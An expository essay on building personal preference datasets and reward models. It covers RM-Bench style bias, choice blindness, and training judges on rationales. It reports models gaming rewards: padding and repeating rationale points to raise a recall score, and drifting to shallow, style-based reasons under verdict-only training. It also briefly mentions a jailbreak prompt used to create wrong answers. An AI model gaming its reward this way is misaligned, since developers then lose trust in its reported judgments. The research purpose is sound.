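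| Same format, one right and one wrong | The right one | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Both right, one formatted and one plain | The formatted one | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The second kind of pair best separates the first two users. But someone who picks the correct answer in one such pair might want only accuracy or might want both, and the last kind of pair separates those two possibilities.

### Crossing content with style

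The same idea underlies the main test of whether reward models confuse style with content. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, took roughly 1,300 prompts about general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety, and prepared a right and a wrong response to each. They tried to make the two differ in substance and little else:

1. **Write the responses.** For general questions, GPT-4o writes a correct answer, and a jailbreak prompt then makes it insert factual errors. Human annotators check both versions. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answers each question several times, and unit tests or known answers identify one right and one wrong attempt. The safety questions pair a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal, or a proper refusal with a harmful answer from an uncensored model.
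2. **Vary the style.** The originals are detailed and use Markdown, the markup that produces headings and lists. GPT-4o removes the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarises that to make a concise one.
3. **Cross them.** Each of the three right versions meets each of the three wrong ones, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

In three of the nine comparisons, the right response has the richer style, and Liu and colleagues call accuracy on these Easy. In another three, the styles match (Normal), and in the last three, the wrong response has the richer style (Hard). A model that judges only content should score about the same on all three groups, while one that relies on length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

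In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

When Liu and colleagues published the benchmark, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models then available, scored 46.6% on the Hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports much higher scores for its successors:

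| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 71.9 | 88.9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 92.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

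The best model loses only four points between Easy and Hard, so a reward model can learn to separate content from style when there is a clear right answer. The V2 models learned this from 26 million curated pairs, and the 40M version also used some discarded pairs with their labels reversed. Reversing a label may correct a mistake about which answer is better in general, but in one user's data it would replace that user's preference with the majority's.

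A reward model can score higher on Hard without getting better at judging content. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted each training pair by its estimated effect on errors at each difficulty level, then retrained a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy, where style can't help, went from 70.6% to 69.1%. The model relied less on style but was no better at recognising the right answer. Setting the weights separately for each subject area raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by only 5.6. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also found that existing methods consistently raised Hard accuracy but lowered Easy accuracy.

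RM-Bench never compares two right answers in different styles, because neither would be the correct choice. That comparison, the last row of the table of users above, is essential for a personal dataset because it is the cleanest test of whether Ines likes formatting. No benchmark score can replace it, since a model can score perfectly on RM-Bench without any information about her.

A style-robust reward model can help a builder sort the pairs a user has already supplied. If the model scores both responses about the same, content probably didn't decide the choice, and the pair is useful evidence about style. If it scores the plainer response much higher, content and style conflict. If it scores the better-formatted response much higher, the pair is like the recipe question, and a rationale shouldn't credit either quality over the other without outside evidence. The sorting will be less reliable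 than the benchmark scores suggest, because many real questions have no single right answer.

### Changing one attribute at a time

When a user's own pairs don't separate the reasons, the builder can make pairs that do. For the recipe question, a language model could rewrite the correct table as a paragraph. Ines would then choose between a table and a paragraph that give the same weights.

The rewriting has to change only what the builder wants to test, which is hard to do. In RM-Bench, the right answers to general questions average 351 tokens (words or parts of words) in their plain detailed form and 40 in their concise form. An answer that short must leave out facts, so anyone who prefers the detailed version may be choosing content rather than style. Right and wrong answers in the same style also differ in length. The wrong plain detailed answers to these questions average 406 tokens,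 about 16% more than the right ones.

Removing Markdown is a safer edit because the words can stay the same. Tone is harder to change safely because a friendly version of the twelve-step kettle answer might drop a step or add encouragement, and the user could be reacting to either. A builder can reduce these problems by having the same model rewrite both responses, then listing the facts in each version and rejecting rewrites that add or lose any.

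Rewritten pairs also need new labels. To find out whether formatting influenced Ines, the builder has to show her the new pair, because a model's prediction that she would choose the table is only a guess. The prediction is still useful for checking a rationale. If the rationale gives accuracy as the reason but the prediction changes when only the formatting does, the prediction wasn't based on the stated reason.

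A user will put up with only a few extra questions, so it matters which ones the builder asks. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, describe a way to choose them. They studied app screens that a language model generates on request, and treated a new user as a mixture of earlier users whose tastes they already knew. Let $\pi_t$ be the probabilities after $t$ answers and $H$ their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The next pair $x$ is the one with the largest expected information gain:

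$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\pi_t) - \sum_{c} p(c \mid x, \pi_t)\, H(\pi_{t+1})$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the distribution after updating on $c$ with Bayes' rule. A builder can use the same formula with candidate reasons in place of earlier users. If accuracy and formatting start out equally likely as the reason, another pair like the recipe question has an expected gain of zero. The expected gain is 0.15 bits for a pair that changes only one attribute and 0.53 bits for a pair that sets accuracy against formatting.

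Asking a new user a few questions may improve predictions only slightly. Peng and colleagues predicted new users' choices with 61.1% accuracy from earlier users' tastes alone, and with 62.0% accuracy after each new user had answered eight well-chosen comparisons. Tastes in screen design may be unusually hard to predict, and the method compares whole people instead of specific reasons, but the small gain is a reason not to expect a few questions to reveal much.

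### Using a stated reason to train the reward model

If the true reason is available, a reward model can learn more from it than from the label alone. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called ReCouPLe. Its examples involve robots, but the problem is the same as with the recipe. A person trains a robot arm to pick up a box that is large enough for toys, and in every training example the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can fit every label using colour alone, and it will then choose wrongly when the large box is blue.

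ReCouPLe represents a recording $\tau$ of the robot's movements as a vector $\phi(\tau)$. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $\eta$ and the person's reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the product $\phi(\tau)^\top\eta$. The method splits the recording's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

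The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\eta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\eta$. Training then uses two main terms. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the part of the reward linked to the reason has to explain the choice. The second, in the stricter version of the method, penalises any difference in the rest of the reward between the preferred recording $\tau_w$ and the other one, $\tau_l$:

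$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_\perp(\tau_w) - r_\perp(\tau_l)\big)^2$$

A looser version only encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to exceed the difference in $r_\perp$. Both versions also cap the share of the reward that can come from $r_\parallel$, so that the model doesn't discard everything else it needs for the task.

Each box can be described by two numbers, size and then colour, and the reward is their sum. The large red box (1, 1) scores 2 and the small blue box (0, 0) scores 0, so half of the red box's lead comes from colour. Swapping the colours produces a tie between the large blue box (1, 0) and the small red box (0, 1). The reason "because it is larger" points along (1, 0), so the penalty on $r_\perp$ pushes the model to stop rewarding redness. The large blue box then wins by 1 to 0.

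Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation, with cubes whose size and colour always went together in training. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right movement after they swapped the colours, when they trained on two tasks:

| Method | Picking up the cube | Placing the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Labels only, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
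| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Adding reasons to the training hardly helped on its own. The gain came from requiring the reason to account for the preference and removing the influence of everything else. The stricter version suits these pairs because only size mattered. In another test, where several reasons applied and background colour was the distraction, the looser version did better, with 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks against 71.3% and 76.0%. But with four cube tasks, the stricter version scored 86.0% on pulling the cube, below the 90.7% for labels alone.

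The method also worked when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, with the stricter version scoring 78.3% on picking up the cube. If this holds for text, a builder could ask users to explain only some of their choices, and the method could still help with the rest.

But every reason in these experiments was true, because the researchers generated the preferences and the reasons together. If the real reason were size and the stated reason were "because it is red", training would move the reward onto colour and suppress size. Similarly, if a language model guessed that Ines chose the recipe answer for its accuracy when she liked its table, ReCouPLe would train the reward model to ignore the table. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain. They tested the method only on simulated robots, so its performance on AI responses is unknown.

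### Asking the user

The obvious way to get a user's true reason is to ask for it, as Peng and colleagues did in their study of generated screens. Twenty people had each judged the same 600 pairs. The researchers invited all twenty back to explain their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, where the group had split 10–10 or 11–9, and thirteen took part. They saw each pair again with their earlier choice, wrote a short reason, and could change their minds. They kept 92.7% of their 1,378 choices and changed about 100.

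That figure is weak evidence about whether the reasons were true, because a stable choice can still come with a false reason. It is also a weak test of stability, since participants could see their earlier choice and keeping it required no effort. A better test would show the pair again without the earlier choice, perhaps with the two sides reversed.

People tended to give the same kinds of reason from one prompt to the next. Peng and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves and compared what each person emphasised in each half. The median correlation was 0.92 for readability against visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity against completeness. It was lower for the use of images (0.68) and for light or dark colours (0.53), where fewer people had written enough to compare. But people would also be consistent if they were repeating a fixed belief about their tastes that had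 little to do with how they chose.

Asking users for reasons takes a lot of their time. The original comparisons took 15 to 24 seconds each, while giving a reason took two to three minutes. Ines could make about seven more choices in the time it takes her to explain one.

Peng and colleagues also compared choices with users' general descriptions of their tastes. Twelve new people wrote a short profile and made eight comparisons. A language model then used the profile to generate 16 screens for each request, and two methods each picked one. The method that used the comparisons won 60% of its contests against all rivals, and the one that relied on the profile won 51%. The first method also drew on thousands of judgments from earlier users, so this doesn't prove that choices are more informative than words. But some participants did choose against their own descriptions, such as people who said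 they liked minimal screens but sometimes picked denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

### Reasons that did not drive the choice

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their best-known demonstration, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Asked why, they described differences between the stockings, and no one mentioned position.

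Preference data often come from showing users two responses side by side, and a response's position could also influence which one they choose. A generated rationale would then attribute the choice to a difference in the text, and the user might do the same if asked. Randomising the positions prevents this from biasing the whole dataset in one direction, but it doesn't correct the rationale for any single pair.

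Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's reports more directly in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then were handed the photograph and explained their choice. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, according to a later account in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

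In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online read conversations, chose the better of two responses, and then wrote a justification with only one response on the screen. In four trials per person, the screen showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but praised the other answer as specific and accurate when it was shown as their choice, even though it described Lucifer as a planet.

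Language models decided whether each justification reported the swap, and counted only explicit statements that the response was the wrong one, so they may have missed participants who noticed but didn't bother to object. Others wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered it at some level. The participants were also paid to judge other people's conversations, whereas Ines asked her own question and will use the answer, so she may remember her choice better. However, the study of children and adolescents found that personal relevance made no difference to choice blindness.

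A dataset builder can't pick out the false reasons by how they read. Wu found that when people didn't notice their choice had been swapped, their justifications were about as long as those for choices they had actually made, and took about as long to write. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that in the research on faces, reasons for swapped and unswapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

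Language models have a similar weakness. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine almost never accepted this while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation included only their choice, some models accepted the false claim much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. A model may therefore be no better than a person at explaining a choice after the fact.

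### When people do know their reasons

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had scores on nine attributes, such as size for homes or plot quality for films. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films.

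People also described their own weights more accurately than observers did, even though the observers had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. This suggests that people were not just inferring their tastes from their behaviour, which is all a model with access to the labels can do.

In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained a single choice, often with the wrong item in front of them, without being told which features to consider. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes, varied them independently, and asked about a long series of choices. Position was not among the attributes, so the study doesn't show that people would have noticed its influence. AI responses are more like the faces in the choice-blindness experiments than the homes in the Morris study, since nobody lists their features. A builder can make the task easier for users by naming a few real differences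 between the responses and asking how much each one usually matters, instead of asking for an open explanation of one choice.

### What a stated reason is still good for

A stated reason is evidence that the builder should weigh, and it is most useful on pairs like the recipe question, where the choice itself has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose people who want accuracy say so 80% of the time, and people who like formatting say "accuracy" 40% of the time because it sounds more respectable. If Ines says she wanted accuracy, the ratio is 2, which raises an even chance to 67%. If she says she liked the table, the ratio is 3 in favor of formatting. An unflattering reason may therefore deserve more trust than a flattering one. A single choice between accuracy and formatting would still be stronger evidence than either statement.

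These percentages are guesses, but a builder can estimate them by taking users who have made enough conflicting choices to reveal their tastes and checking how often their stated reasons match those tastes. The same comparison would show whether reasons users select from a list are more accurate than reasons they write freely.

Users can also give reasons that neither the builder nor the model had considered. Ines might say that she wanted to copy the weights into a spreadsheet, which would explain her choice without any lasting preference for accuracy or formatting. A model's rationales can be compared with human ones, such as those in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which annotators explained their judgments.

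How useful a user's reason is depends on how the builder asks for it. The builder should ask immediately after the choice and keep both responses visible, because Wu's participants could see only one. The dataset should record which differences the question mentioned, and store the user's words separately from any rationale that a model wrote. The builder can then use the reason to choose the next pair. If Ines says she liked the table, the builder can show her two correct conversions, one in a table and one in a paragraph. If she picks the paragraph, the odds that she made her first choice for accuracy rise by a factor of 5, whatever reason she gave.

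## Right choice, wrong reason

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) introduced HelpSteer3, a dataset in which professional annotators compared pairs of responses to general, coding, scientific and multilingual requests and explained their preferences in writing. A single user's records usually lack such explanations. With them, researchers can check how often a model that picks the annotators' preferred response also gives their reasons. The models in these studies write their rationales without seeing the label, so the results also indicate what a consistency filter would keep.

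### How many right verdicts have flawed rationales

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' rationales with the annotators' reasons on HelpSteer3's validation set. In one example, the human reviewer preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution because the second contained historical errors. The model also picked the first, so a consistency filter would keep its rationale, but the model wrote that both answers were factually correct and that the first was better structured.

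The percentages they report are shares of the right verdicts, not of all pairs. Multiplying them by each model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 gives the shares of all pairs:

| Model | Verdict right | Rationale flawed, among right verdicts | Right verdict, flawed rationale, among all pairs | Right verdict, sound rationale, among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26.1% | 21% | 61% |
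| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 33.6% | 27% | 53% |
| RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model | 65% | 44.2% | 29% | 36% |

A filter that kept Gemini's correct judgments would keep 82 of every 100 pairs, and about 21 of those would have a flawed rationale. For RM-R1, nearly half of the kept rationales would be flawed. Wang and colleagues write that the problem affects 20–30% of correct predictions, but two of the three figures above are higher. The range better fits the problem's share of all pairs.

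"Flawed" here means too different from what the annotators wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the scorer, compares the points in the two texts. If the annotators made $n_h$ points, the model made $n_m$, and $m$ of them match, the similarity score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n_h + n_m}$$

Two points match only if they have the same meaning and favour the same response. When Wang and colleagues later use this score in training, they treat a rationale as sound if $F_1$ is above 0.5. They don't state the cut-off they used for the percentages in the table.

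They found very little of this on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, because these have many possible answers and bad reasoning rarely ends in the right one. With only two options, lucky guesses are common. For this reason, developers who train models on mathematics often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so that the model must supply the answer. A preference pair can't be rewritten this way because it is a choice between two responses.

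Part of the gap between the two tasks may also come from how the reasoning is scored. A mathematical derivation is either valid or not, but a preference can have several good reasons, and an annotator may write down only some of them.

Wang and colleagues also found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed rationales. This is less informative than it sounds, because a rationale that argues for the wrong response will rarely match points made for the right one.

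To validate the scoring, they labelled 49 rationales from HelpSteer3 by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini's comparison of the main points agreed with 45 of the 49 labels, or 92%. With so few samples, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. Across that range, if the scorer makes mistakes equally often on sound and flawed rationales, Gemini's own rate of 26.1% would correspond to a true rate between 11% and 24%, while RM-R1's rate would hardly change, at 41% to 44%. The difference between the strong model and the weak one is therefore more reliable than the exact figure for the strong one, although Gemini was also scoring its own rationales.

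### Counting the reasons a model recovers

A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure how much of the annotators' reasoning a model found. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces rationale consistency, the share of a human judge's stated reasons that also appear in a model's rationale. The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, 250 from each of four domains, and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into single, specific claims. They kept pairs with three to seven claims, for an average of 4.4 per pair.

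The model being tested then lists five reasons in order of importance. A second model, the evaluator, compares each human point $i$ with each model reason $j$ and gives a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. A vague reason gets 0, even if it concerns the right topic. The points are matched one to one:

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S^{(k)}}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

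Here $\pi$ is a set of matches in which each human point and each model reason appears at most once, and $S$ is the total score of the best such set. $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human points for pair $k$, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Without the one-to-one rule, one broad reason such as "the response doesn't follow the instructions" could get credit for several human points.

The paper's main illustration compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and a limit of 100. The annotators read the limit as characters and preferred the second response. They made four points:

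| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The first response never mentions the name Tips | Found | Missed |
| The first response uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| The first response exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| The second response leaves out playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| **Rationale consistency** | **75%** | **0%** |

Both models picked the second response. But o3-mini justified its choice by citing the response's emoji, its label for each option, and its heading, which gave the length as fewer than 100 characters. It did not check the length. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar outcome accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

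None of the 19 models tested scored much above 0.4, which means finding fewer than two of the 4.4 points that human annotators listed for an average pair. The top scorers included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, so newer models may do better. It is hard to say how bad 0.4 is, because the main results don't include a human score on the same scale. Each list can combine comments from several annotators, and another careful annotator might also recover only some of them.

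The ranking of models seems more reliable than their absolute scores. Two quite different evaluator models gave almost identical scores ($R^2 = 0.983$). On 207 creative-writing pairs with reasons from other annotators, the models also ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.85).

The researchers call the pattern in o3-mini "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that the model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini intended to mislead anyone.

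### What happens when only the verdict earns a reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict repeatedly applies the same rule as a consistency filter. The studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several judgments of the same pair, typically eight. Training makes a judgment more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. When every verdict in the group is right, the rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing about which rationale was best.

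*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and Chen and colleagues both measured rationales before and after this kind of training. Chen and colleagues, whose RIGHTDIFF procedure splits judging into stages, use the term "spurious correctness" for correct verdicts that the reference evidence does not support.

| Measure | Before | Reward for the verdict only | Reward for the verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
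| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Spurious correctness, RIGHTDIFF ablation | 11.5% | 21.6% | 5.1% |
| Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 pairs | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Reference evidence recovered, HelpSteer3 pairs | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |

All five measures got worse when only the verdict earned a reward, and a developer watching outcome accuracy would have missed the decline. On Chen and colleagues' HelpSteer3 pairs, accuracy rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, while spurious correctness doubled. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.8%.

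*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also shows how the rationales changed. DeepSeek-R1 labelled each reason for seven kinds of flaw. The largest increase was in reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, which grew from 18% to 62% of all reasons. Reasons that mentioned only style, and reasons that nobody could check, also became more common. Remarks like "Response B is more detailed" replaced specific evidence, such as the location of an error. The researchers conclude that the model stopped doing laborious checks because easier cues earned almost the same reward.

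Chen and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring about a single round of filtering. Spurious correctness on the HelpSteer3 pairs was 27.6% for a model only prompted to use their format, compared with 10.8% for the model they fine-tuned on 50,000 filtered examples. The later training on verdicts alone reversed about 70% of that improvement.

But one Qwen model wrote the filtered examples and another wrote the reference evidence for the test. Fine-tuning on the first model's reasons could make a student's reasons resemble a related model's without making them more accurate. Because RIGHTDIFF treats most differences in style as immaterial, a rationale that correctly attributed a choice to a friendly tone could also count as spurious.

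*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar split between accuracy and reasoning. On RewardBench 2, it compares an 8-billion-parameter model whose training took its rationales into account with a 14-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts alone. The smaller model scored 4.2 points higher on a measure that gives no credit for spurious correctness, and its spurious correctness was 4.2 points lower. The two models therefore seem to have picked the right response about equally often and to have differed only in how often their reasons were sound.

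### Rewarding the rationale as well

The obvious remedy is to reward a good rationale, but a lot depends on how the developer combines its score with the verdict's. Take four judgments of one pair, where a good rationale scores 0.75 and a poor one 0.25:

| Judgment | Verdict only | Bonus for right verdicts | Multiplication | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, good rationale | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
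| Right verdict, poor rationale | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Wrong verdict, good rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong verdict, poor rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the group | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 1 |

Simply adding the rationale and verdict scores rewards a plausible rationale even when the verdict is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, addition resulted in 10.2% spurious correctness and 74.0% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 5.1% and 76.1% for multiplication.

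Wang and colleagues give the bonus only to right verdicts. The reward is $1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}}$ for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for an output in the wrong format. $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the rationale's $F_1$ score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus (0.5 in the example). When they also gave the bonus to wrong verdicts, rationale scores stagnated or declined later in training.

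*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and Chen and colleagues both multiply the two scores. In the example, a right verdict with a poor rationale then earns only the group's average reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. With the bonus, it still earns more than the average. Multiplication therefore rewards lucky guesses less, but it depends more on the rationale score. If a model gives a true reason that no annotator listed, multiplication can reduce its reward to zero, the same as for a wrong verdict, while the bonus method would still give it 1.

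These experiments show that wrong verdicts shouldn't earn credit for their rationales, but they don't directly compare the bonus with multiplication. Rewarding only the rationale doesn't work either. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model trained that way began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

The rationale score itself can also depend on the order of the reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses average precision in training:

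$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ has a match}]$$

$P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match a human point. Suppose the annotators made four points and the model found two of them. If these are its first and third reasons, it scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The model therefore scores higher if it puts its strongest reasons first.

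The judges with better rationales also gave more accurate verdicts. With the multiplied reward, a 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 76.8% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 84.6% and 80.3%. Another model trained using the larger judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% when the judge had learned from verdicts alone.

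Wang and colleagues found a smaller improvement in accuracy. Their seven-billion-parameter model did better with the rationale reward on all seven tests. They report an average of 64.8% with the reward, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain over the version without it is 1.9 percentage points, not 3.2.

The effect was much larger when they used the judges to choose between answers. With no selection, a small model passed 77.1% of the tests in HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. Using the judge trained only on verdicts to pick the best of eight attempts lowered the rate to 75.0%, while using the judge trained with the rationale reward raised it to 86.0%. On mathematics problems, the results for the two judges were much closer, at 66.0% and 67.6%.

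### Limiting the number of claims

A model rewarded for matching human points can raise its score by making more points. Wang and colleagues first scored rationales by recall, the share of human points that the model found. The model learned to write far too many points, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

The $F_1$ score discourages listing extra reasons because unmatched points lower it. If the annotators made three points and the model gives three reasons that match them all, it scores 1. If it gives twelve reasons and only three match, it scores 0.4. But in longer training runs, the model began to repeat the same point, and its rationale score rose while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed the scorer to check for repetition first and give any repetitive rationale a zero.

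Chen and colleagues set an explicit limit. If a model makes $M$ claims and the reference list contains $K$, only the first

$$L = \min(M, K)$$

count towards its score. Further claims can't earn anything. Without this limit, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3, and spurious correctness was 6.8% instead of 5.1%. Dropping the one-to-one rule was worse and raised it to 9.4%, because broad statements could then match several items.

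Average precision has no such limit. An unmatched reason at the end of the list never lowers the score, and an extra match raises it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* limits models to five reasons during testing but not during training, so anyone who copies its reward should probably add a limit.

As a further safeguard, one version of Chen and colleagues' scoring prompt shows the scorer both responses. A claim that misdescribes them gets no credit, however closely it resembles the reference.

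### MetaRM and pairs without human reasons

Most preference datasets contain labels but no human reasons. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, only 36,255 of 164,062 training pairs, about 22%, came with them. For the rest they use MetaRM, a second model that predicts what score a rationale would have received if human reasons had been available:

1. The judge writes rationales and verdicts for HelpSteer3 pairs, and the scorer compares them with the annotators' reasons.
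2. MetaRM receives the prompt, both responses and the judge's rationale, but not the human reasons. It learns to predict the combined reward, which is 0 for a wrong verdict and between 1 and $1+\lambda$ for a right one.
3. On pairs without human reasons, the judge gets 0 for a wrong verdict and $1 + \max(0, \hat R - 1)$ for a right one, where $\hat R$ is MetaRM's prediction. MetaRM can therefore add a bonus but can't take away the reward for being right.
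4. As the judge changes, MetaRM continues to learn from its newest rationales on the HelpSteer3 pairs.

Step 4 matters because the judge's writing changes during training. A MetaRM that stopped learning became steadily less accurate at scoring the new rationales.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues hid the human reasons for half of HelpSteer3. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests:

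| Reward on the half without human reasons | Qwen-based judge, 7 billion parameters | Llama-based judge, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM, fixed after initial training | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM, updated during training | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM's prediction alone, ignoring the label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

The updated version did about as well as training with human reasons for every pair. The simple alternative, in the first row, did worse than ignoring the human reasons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting rewards, because a right verdict with a careless rationale received the highest possible reward on only one half of the data.

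MetaRM learns what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention, and Wang and colleagues warn that this may not transfer to groups with different preferences. The risk is greater for a single user. If annotators rarely mention a friendly tone, MetaRM will probably give a low score to the correct explanation of why Ines liked the chatty answer about her kettle. A builder with many users could instead train MetaRM on the reasons some of them gave for their choices, although none of these studies tested this.

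### When the annotators' reasons are incomplete

All these scores compare a model's reasons with a list written by people, and a model can give a good reason that isn't on the list. Suppose six valid reasons favour one response. An annotator writes down three, and a model independently picks three of the same six at random. Its $F_1$ score exceeds 0.5 only if at least two reasons match, so 50% of these rationales would count as flawed, although every reason in them is valid. That rate is higher than any of the three models' rates in the first table.

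A model can also lose credit for making extra points. If the annotators identify a fatal error, then under the scoring instructions that error counts as their only point. A model that finds the error and adds two other important points gets an $F_1$ score of exactly 0.5, just short of the cut-off, even if both additions are true.

Preparing the lists removes further reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* instructed GPT-5 to keep only specific problems and to drop subjective remarks and comments that contradicted each other. In one conversation, a user claimed that "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this out as irrelevant to the responses. When GPT-5 later judged the same pair, one of its own reasons mentioned Douglas Hurd and matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% because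 rationale consistency, unlike an $F_1$ score, doesn't penalise extra reasons.

The instruction to keep only problems is a serious limitation for personal preferences. "I liked the friendly tone" is subjective and doesn't describe a problem, so the procedure would probably drop it.

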